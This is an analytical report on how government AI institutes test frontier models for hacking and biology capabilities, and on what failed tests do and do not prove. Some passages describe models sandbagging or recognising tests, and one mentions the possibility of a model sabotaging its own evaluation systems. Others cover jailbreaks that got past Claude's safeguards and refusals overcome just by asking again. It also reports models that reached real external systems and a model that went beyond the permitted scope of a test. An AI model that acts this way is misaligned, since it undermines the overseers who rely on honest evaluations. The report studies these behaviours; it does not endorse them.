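The biology tests consisted of questions about ordinary biology. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledge in the Claude report that the tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons.

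**Software and AI development.** The US institute asked models to improve the speed or quality of small AI systems. The UK institute set tasks that would take a human expert between a few minutes and several hours, and adapted many of them from METR's. Both models did reasonably well on the short tasks and almost always failed the long machine-learning ones.

The institutes reported on safeguards only for Claude. Without a jailbreak, Claude gave unhelpful answers to 98% of the US institute's harmful requests. Under each of four jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, at least half of its answers scored four or five out of five for helpfulness. The UK institute reused a jailbreak prompt it had developed against the previous Claude. With this prompt, the new model complied with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. The prompt barely affected Claude's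 score on a difficult science exam, which suggests it didn't make the model noticeably less capable. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

### How far to trust the scores

Each report gives a standard error, which measures how much a score might have changed if the testers had picked different tasks. It was 8 percentage points for o1's 45% on Cybench and 7.6 for the best reference model's 35%, so the ranges overlap. o1 also solved every task the other models solved, plus more, which is better evidence that it was stronger on this test. At the UK's apprentice level, Claude led its predecessor by only one task out of 14.

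The standard error also leaves out the effects of the testers' own choices, which can be large. The institutes scored the upgraded Claude twice, as the subject of the first report and as a reference model in the second. Between November and December, its result at the apprentice level rose from 36% to 46%, while its average on the US task of improving AI models fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes had changed some of the tasks and limits in the meantime. The US institute, for instance, went from five attempts of up to 60 messages to ten attempts of up to 100. Differences like these could easily produce a ten-point gap between two models.

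The institutes have also made small mistakes. The o1 report's summary gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the detailed results give 36%, as does the online summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The UK institute admitted that it had not attempted some tasks the intended number of times in its software tests of Claude, and that it might have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

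The tests may also have missed some abilities. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers only partly worked around this. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) note that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many tests. The UK institute said it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. In both exercises, the institutes also spent much less on each task than a human specialist would have cost, and a well-funded attacker could pay for many more attempts.

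### Who compares the score with the threshold?

The institutes described their findings as preliminary and partial, and said that judging the risk would require information they had not examined. They did not say in either report that the model tested was safe to release or that it had stayed below the developer's capability threshold. Both reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release".

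OpenAI itself assessed o1 against its risk thresholds. According to the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower. It rated o1 medium for chemical and biological threats because its own tests found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not rate this risk higher on the grounds that such experts already know a great deal and that non-experts could not use the model to create a threat. OpenAI rated the o1 models low for cybersecurity.

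The statement about non-experts is an inability claim, and the US institute's biology test could neither confirm nor refute it because no novices took part and the questions weren't about weapons. o1 fell short of experts on most of the question sets, which is mildly reassuring, but a model that is worse than an expert can still greatly help a novice. The institute said it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities might translate into real-world risk.

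Comparing a new model with earlier ones doesn't fill this gap. Releasing a model that is only slightly better than the last may add little danger, but a series of small improvements can still take models past a threshold. To catch that, testers would need threshold scores fixed in advance, which AISI had called a longer-term ambition.

The institutes set no such scores in either report. By December 2025, UK AISI was assessing models' chemical and biological abilities against developers' own thresholds, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the report doesn't name the models or companies behind its results, so readers can't use it to check what a particular developer said about its model.

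## Why does a failed test not prove that a model is incapable?

Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but failure is good evidence of inability only if the testers set the right task and tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, which completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. CAISI (2026) concluded from that one success that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. The nine failures did not count against this conclusion. If the success was equally likely to come on any of the ten attempts, a team that stopped after five would have had a 50% chance of missing it.

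A success does not always prove capability either, because models sometimes "solve" a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. UK AISI reports that every model it has checked for this kind of cheating attempted it. Testers therefore need to look at how a model succeeded before they count the result.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts will fail ten in a row with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. UK AISI ran most tasks ten times per model for its 2025 trends report. With that many attempts, it would more often than not have recorded no successes for such a model. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, which is more than 99%.

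Testers who have seen ten failures can also work backwards to find the highest success rate, p, that would still produce ten straight failures 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives a p of about 26%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. A model that fails all ten attempts could therefore still have a success rate of about one in four.

| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this if the true success rate is 5% | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
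|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

Whether a 5% success rate is dangerous depends on how many times an attacker can fail. In tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, even with a generous computing budget, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. But someone attacking a real company may get only a few tries before the defenders notice.

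These calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. Fresh runs of the same model on the same task come fairly close to this. But if the testers forgot to supply a necessary tool, every run fails for the same reason, and the testers learn no more from 100 failures than from one. The upper bound then applies only to the model in that faulty set-up.

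Attempts at different tasks also can't be treated as repeated attempts at the same task. In the statistical model that CAISI (2026) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chance of success depends on the gap between an AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. An AI model that averages 5% across 20 tasks might solve one every time and never solve the other 19, in which case more attempts would reveal nothing new.

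Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeated answers to very hard academic questions. Resubmitting raised scores by about 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback, and by about 25 when they learned whether each answer was right.

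### A larger budget for each attempt

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) a model can use on one attempt. A model that reaches the limit fails the test, but it might have succeeded if allowed to continue.

Token limits mattered less until late 2025, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. Newer models make better use of them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

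The token cap affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. AISI also estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

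More attempts can't always make up for a small token budget per attempt. AISI found that no model completed the simulated company attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so 100 attempts capped at 10 million each would all have failed. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several short attempts worked best on question sets and worst on tasks where the model had to keep working in the same computer environment. Hacking mostly involves the second kind of task.

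The institutes sometimes limit how many tokens a model can use in a test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI capped one set of tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the trend. Scores from such a test are useful for tracking progress, but they are a poor check on a developer's claim that a model cannot do something.

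A larger token budget doesn't always raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues increased the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million on a set of medical conversations, and the score rose by only 0.3 points. When scores stop rising well before the budget runs out, the remaining failures are better evidence that the model is incapable. Even then, the failures may come from the testers' set-up rather than the model.

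### Better tools and more time

Testers can improve a model's performance without changing the model, a practice called elicitation. They can write better prompts, supply more tools, pick the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in the computing power used for training would.

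AISI staff spent two weeks improving one model's instructions, its command-line tool and the software that organised its work, and measured the effect on AISI's own hacking tests. The model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens as a basic version to reach a 25% success rate.

This experiment also gives a rough idea of what testers lose when a developer gives them little time. A team with only the week or two that AISI's automated tests take could not easily fit in another two weeks of elicitation. The missed gain may not always be 10 points, since it depends on the model and the quality of the initial tools.

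UK AISI says it may be underestimating the upper limit of models' abilities. It often can't retrain a model, and it doesn't always build special tools for the model or give it as much computing power as it could use.

### Tasks that differ from real attacks

If a test is easier than causing the real harm, passing it is weaker evidence that a model could cause that harm, but failing it is stronger evidence that the model couldn't. The reverse is true of a harder test. The simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked has no active defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a planted route to the target. A model that succeeds there may not succeed against a well-defended company, but one that fails there despite good tools and a large budget would probably fail against a harder target too.

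A test can be harder than real life because it leaves the model without a person's help, or because it stops the model before the part that tests the capability in question. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. UK AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

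The most convincing evidence that a model cannot carry out an attack is failure on tasks easier than a real attack. The most convincing evidence that it can is success on tasks at least as hard as a real attack, so the same test is rarely ideal for both purposes.

Results from one area may not apply to another. In a separate test of Kimi K3, CAISI gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. If these were independent attempts at similar tasks, the upper bound on Kimi K3's success rate would be about 7%. But that bound would apply only to flaws in that software, and the same model had already shown that it could break into a weakly defended network by other means.

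### Changes before and after release

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the version they release may be more capable than the one the testers saw. After AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development), which completed the industrial attack in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what leading systems can do.

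An unchanged model can become more useful after release as people build better software around it. UK AISI used a public software engineering test to compare models running with a minimal set of tools against the best systems outside developers had built. In late 2024, when the gap was widest, the better tools raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by 2025, though AISI could not tell whether outside tools had become less important or the test had become too easy.

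Prices also fall, so an attack that needs 50 million tokens may be too expensive for most criminals when a model is released but affordable a year later. Tests before release can't show which tools people will build afterwards, so a claim that a model can't do something may need checking again, even if it was correct at release.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also fail a test because it recognises that it is being tested and does not try to succeed. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises several studies in which leading models could often tell tests from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test.

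A model may fail a test because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and these failures can look just like genuine ones. UK AISI confirmed that some models can sandbag when researchers instruct them to. In 2025 it also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models had decided to underperform on their own, and found none. In a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently, but recognising a test doesn't by itself make a model hide an ability.

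That search is only somewhat reassuring about models released up to October 2025, because the monitor looked for models that wrote about their intention to underperform, and a model might underperform deliberately without writing about it. AISI also tried to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity. Both methods became less accurate when a larger model worked on a complex task, possibly because deliberate failures are hard to tell from ordinary mistakes.

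Apollo Research found more evaluation awareness in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta checked whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour and found effects in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. In Meta's internal tests for those capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta found insufficient evidence of sandbagging. It concluded that the results most likely reflected the model's true abilities. But it acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

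*Evaluation Awareness*, a policy analysis from IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems that their developers used to evaluate them. A model could in principle sabotage such systems to hide an ability. IAPS presents this as a risk and does not say that either model did so.

### When a government and a developer agree

The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability seems much stronger when a government institute and the developer both fail to find that ability. How much stronger depends on whether they could have made the same mistake.

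Suppose the model has the ability, and two testers each have a 50% chance of missing it. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 25% of the time. If using the same tasks, tools and budget means they always miss it together, both will miss it 50% of the time, and the second test adds nothing.

Testers often share methods. Meta tested Muse Spark's hacking ability partly with Cybench, the public set of challenges the US institute had used in 2024. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with a standard agent from Inspect, AISI's testing software, and the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together, with the same simulated network and the same limit of 100 million tokens. Sharing methods makes results easier to compare, but a weakness in a shared method can affect the results of everyone who uses it.

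Irregular worked with AISI and ran hacking tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from all three companies reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems during these tests. The companies attributed this to a misconfiguration. In one case that OpenAI described, the model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. The Next Web (2026) called the shared tester "a single point of failure". This mistake did not hide any abilities, but one that did could have misled all three companies in the same way.

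### How testers can narrow the gap

Government testers can make a failed test more informative by ruling out some causes other than incapability. A model may fail because it refuses to answer, so testers can use a version with reduced safeguards. Meta could not report chemical and biological scores for Claude Opus 4.6, a competitor's model, because the model refused too often. UK AISI can ask for more access than a competitor can. It says that, as a trusted tester, it can have developers' hacking filters switched off. It has also given models internet access to match what a capable attacker would have.

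Secret tasks keep the answers out of a model's training and may also be harder for the model to recognise as tests. According to Kili Technology's summary of Meta's report, 19.8% of Muse Spark's samples on public tests included a statement that it was probably being tested, compared with 2.0% on Meta's internal tests. More realistic settings can also help. In a simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company, UK AISI substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test.

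Choosing different tasks can change the conclusion. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI, whose tests included non-public ones, put it about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, which made a faulty set-up a less likely explanation for the lower scores. But CAISI used fairly small token budgets for its hacking and software tasks, so the model might have done better with larger ones.

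Independent elicitation is most useful when the government team builds its own tools and tries approaches that the developer did not. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget at which a failure is informative, by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks. If a model still fails on unfamiliar tasks with its safeguards off, strong tools and more computing power than a likely attacker could afford, that result supports the developer's claim of inability much better than ten failed attempts could.

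## What have the tests found about hacking ability since 2025?

At the end of 2023, the best AI models usually failed hacking tasks meant for someone in their first few years on the job. By the spring of 2026, a model had taken over an entire simulated company network. Developers' conclusions changed as the scores rose. OpenAI rated its o1 models low for cybersecurity in December 2024. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical", the level above "High" in the company's safety policy.

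### Two years of results without names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 contains the longest public series of results, pooled from two years of tests. It covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025, plus some open-source ones. It does not name the models or their makers, because the institute wanted to show trends rather than rank companies. Many of the charts show the best score that any model had reached by each date, so their lines can never fall, and they describe the strongest model available rather than a typical one.

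Some of the dates are also slightly too early. UK AISI plotted each model at its original release date, even though it had tested later versions of some pre-2025 models. This makes progress look slower than it was.

In late 2023, models succeeded at fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best averaged 50%. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. The tasks that models could finish half the time also got longer, from under ten minutes of a human expert's work in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025.

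In the same report, however, models still rarely captured the second or third flag in AISI's simulated network. A reader at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that models were learning separate skills but could not combine them into an attack.

### Claude Mythos Preview

That conclusion became hard to defend within four months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. The open question was whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking ability, since it had not claimed that the model lacked it.

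AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from what the institute later called pre-deployment testing. On self-contained hacking challenges, the model had five attempts at each of the harder tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded in 73% of all its attempts at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network later used to test Kimi K3. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so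 a higher limit would probably have raised its success rate.

AISI reported in May that the newer version Anthropic supplied afterwards, which also completed the industrial range, finished the company attack in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally able versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The industrial range is better evidence, because the earlier version had never completed it.

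AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The tests partly support Anthropic's alarm because they confirmed a large jump in ability. But Anthropic was worried about the software that much of the world depends on, and tests on a small practice network provide little evidence about the risk to that software.

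### How fast the limit is moving

AISI compares models over time by estimating each one's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for 80% reliability, with 2.5 million tokens per task. To measure task length, the institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

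AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how quickly the horizons double. In November 2025, the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either curve. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Since the longest task would take an expert only about 12 hours, the institute can't tell at what length either model would start to fail. It also can't yet tell whether the two results are part of a new, faster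 trend or a one-off jump.

Six tasks provide limited evidence about long horizons, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. The doubling-time estimate from before Mythos is more reliable, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering. Both sets of tests could share a flaw, such as tasks that are tidier than real work, but they differ enough that the estimated pace is probably about right.

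### Later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and became the second model to complete the company attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI didn't say in its May comparison whether it tested the model before or after release.

OpenAI's own conclusion was less alarming than that result might suggest. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

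AISI's range has no well-protected targets, so GPT-5.5 could complete it and still be below Critical. When it wrote about Mythos Preview, AISI had already warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. It said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), again treated the model as High. Later that month AISI published a chart of results on the company attack. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber tests. AISI was still testing GPT-5.6 Sol after its release. OpenAI said that in an exercise that began on 25 July, the model twice went beyond the permitted scope of the test.

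The exact scores of the strongest models are harder to find. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, also from July, reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the company attack. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts, but CAISI doesn't name them. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. The hacking section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives scores from OpenAI's own tests and from the private company Irregular, but none from either government institute. The institutes may well have tested Astra's hacking ability without publishing the results. AISI published a test of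 Astra on 28 September, after release, but says it measured how often the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Because that test was about the model's behaviour, it can't confirm or refute a rating of its ability.

The largest gap in the public record concerns Google's models. Google has said that AISI tests them, but AISI's list of posts as of late October 2026 includes no cyber evaluation devoted to a named Google model. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the government's results agree with Google's conclusions about hacking.

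### Open models and the shrinking lead

Most of the detailed public results since the spring concern Chinese models with open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at the company attack, with 100 million tokens per attempt.

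GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the company attack, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. On the company attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

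AISI considers the result on the short tasks more reliable than the result on the ranges because it has only a few ranges. It also can't always tell whether a model gets stuck in a range because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it is bad at keeping a long plan going. AISI didn't spend time getting the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

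The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the company attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame these refusals just by asking again.

CAISI's published assessments show the same Chinese developers improving quickly. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only modestly better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model, and behind leading American models. Eight months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the company attack once in ten attempts. The institutes tested Kimi K3 after its release but published their first results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to make the weights public. They could run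 only a few of their tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, the public test built on 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The assessment doesn't mention any conclusion by Moonshot about Kimi K3's hacking ability, so there is no claim to compare with these results.

The table shows results on the company attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

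| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | On a chart only |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | On a chart only |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The gap between closed and open models limits how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep people from getting an ability. If a company restricts access to a dangerous model, defenders have time to fix their systems only until an open model catches up. AISI cautions that the past gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

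### Do the simulations overstate the danger?

Sceptics argue that success in a simulation is weak evidence that a model could carry out a real attack. The Last Ones has only about 20 machines, no defenders and a planted route to the target. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

According to Epoch AI, some critics also took GPT-5.5's similar performance to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests as a sign that Anthropic had been exaggerating. AISI's results are broadly consistent with the comparison, since GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on the company attack. The similarity is a fair reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it does little to challenge AISI's finding that Mythos could take over a weakly defended network, since two equally capable models can both be dangerous.

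Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from private testing of Astra. Irregular found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also scored 52% on tasks that tested evasion, against 51% for its predecessor, while its other scores rose. Evasion matters most when someone is monitoring the network, and the government ranges don't include such monitoring.

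OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Its staff had Astra try to hack a widely used browser and a hardened operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no expert help. OpenAI reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The browser attack first took 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and then another 12 hours to work on the official release. The tests used laboratory copies with no security team defending them, but the software was real and nobody had planted the flaws.

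AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers also tested models on a real system, checking whether they could find security mistakes in AISI's own cloud platform. The test was partly meant to show how useful models are to defenders, so it is only indirect evidence of how well models can carry out attacks.

The sceptics are right that no published government test shows a model beating an alert, well-equipped defender. Their case is much weaker for finding software flaws, where the evidence no longer depends on simulations. It also offers little reassurance to organisations with small, badly defended networks, because the test ranges resemble those networks fairly closely.

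### Why claims of inability were hardest to sustain in hacking

In hacking tests, the model does the work itself on a computer, and software can check whether the attack succeeded. A developer therefore can't play down a strong result as it could with a biology exam, by arguing that a novice would still fail in the laboratory.

Hacking also draws on the same skills as programming, and every leading AI developer is trying to improve those skills in its models. When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it described the gains in coding and cybersecurity together. A company can train a model to refuse hacking requests, but it would struggle to make a model much better at programming without also making it better at finding flaws in programs.

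Developers' capability claims go out of date sooner when models improve faster. If a developer's best model can handle tasks a quarter as long as those at its capability threshold, its time horizon has to double twice to reach the threshold. That takes 16 months at AISI's older estimate of the doubling time and a little over nine at its newer one, so the developer's next release may already be at the threshold.

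Finally, developers need tests that their models still fail, and they are running out. OpenAI dropped two of the tests it had used to decide whether a model was High in cybersecurity, because its models had become too good for the scores to be very informative. It had first treated a model as High in February 2026. From then on, its main remaining claim about what its models couldn't do in hacking was that they were below Critical, and by August it could no longer rule out that level for Astra.

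## What have the tests found about biology, chemistry and autonomous work since 2025?

AI models now outscore specialists on many written biology tests, but there is much less evidence that they can help a beginner do the laboratory work.

Most of the public government evidence comes from the Trends Report of December 2025. AISI's list of posts showed no second edition as of late October 2026, so many of the figures below describe models at least a year old.

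### Questions, protocols and troubleshooting

At the start of 2024, a model first beat the biologists' baseline of 38% on UK AISI's open-ended questions. By late 2025, according to AISI, the best model was 60% above that baseline, which is about 61% of the marks. Models lagged behind on the chemistry questions, where the baseline is 48%, but were catching up quickly.

Writing a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is harder than answering questions. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using a leading model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

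Odds 4.7 times higher mean a less than 4.7-fold increase in the success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the other group would have. That is still a large effect, but participants only had to write instructions, not carry them out.

Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask how to fix it. Human experts scored 44% on those about biology. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that UK AISI tested could. The best model scored a little over 80%, which is almost 90% higher than the experts' score. AISI also asked questions that paired a photograph, such as one of a dish of bacterial colonies, with wording a novice might use. Models first beat experts on these in mid-2025.

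According to the same report, models could search online databases for the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, even without being told which sequences to look for. But they struggled to complete the design, for example by joining the sequences in the wrong order.

Newer tests give models more of this kind of computer work. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes one, ReproBAIT, which AISI built with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Some developers of specialised biology software withhold details of how it works, partly to prevent misuse. ReproBAIT checks whether an AI agent can rebuild such software from limited information. SecureBio ran the test on a version of GPT-6 Astra without biology safeguards. According to OpenAI, the tools that model rebuilt across six tasks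 reached 83% of the originals' published performance, compared with 69% for those rebuilt by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From knowledge to practical help

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes knowledge alone as "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would also have to obtain materials, perform delicate procedures by hand, notice failures and work out their causes. Experienced scientists often rely on tacit knowledge for this, which is skill learned through practice that nobody has fully written down. A written exam can test whether a model knows the remedy for a failed experiment, but not whether a beginner would describe the failure correctly or could apply the remedy.

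UK AISI has studied this step directly but has published very little about the results. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI took this as a sign that the models' skill at troubleshooting translates into real help. But it gave no success rates and did not say how novices without a model had done. The link between use and success is also ambiguous, because persistent people may both ask the model more questions and succeed more often regardless of its help.

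The randomised trial of 153 novices described earlier did include a comparison group, and about as many people completed the core workflow without a model as with one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that this gives some confidence against a large effect. It also reports signs of modest help, since participants with a model completed tasks in fewer attempts and finished some earlier. AISI's finding is compatible with this, because novices who succeed with a model might have succeeded without it.

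A modest effect would be hard to detect in any study of this kind. If 5% of novices succeeded alone and 10% succeeded with a model, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The trial's result also applies only to the models of mid-2025, and models keep changing.

A high score on test questions is most worrying when the user is a trained biologist moving into an unfamiliar speciality, because that person already has the practical skills. It is the weakest evidence about what a beginner could do alone in a laboratory, the case that several developers' thresholds describe.

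### From "lacks the ability" to "cannot rule it out"

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it said that people without expertise could not use the model to create a biological threat. AISI had already seen a model beat experts at troubleshooting and was starting to see models produce feasible protocols. These results did not contradict OpenAI, because neither involved a beginner doing the work, but they made its claim depend more on the difficulty of laboratory work. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to people with basic training.

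In September 2026, OpenAI similarly said it was treating GPT-6 Astra as "High" in biology "precautionarily". The High level means that a model could give novices meaningful help to create a known severe threat. OpenAI based its decision on four written tests, each with a threshold score drawn from experts' results.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
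|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols, open-ended | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, open-ended | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for hands-on knowledge only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct. This gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's knowledge. OpenAI said that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

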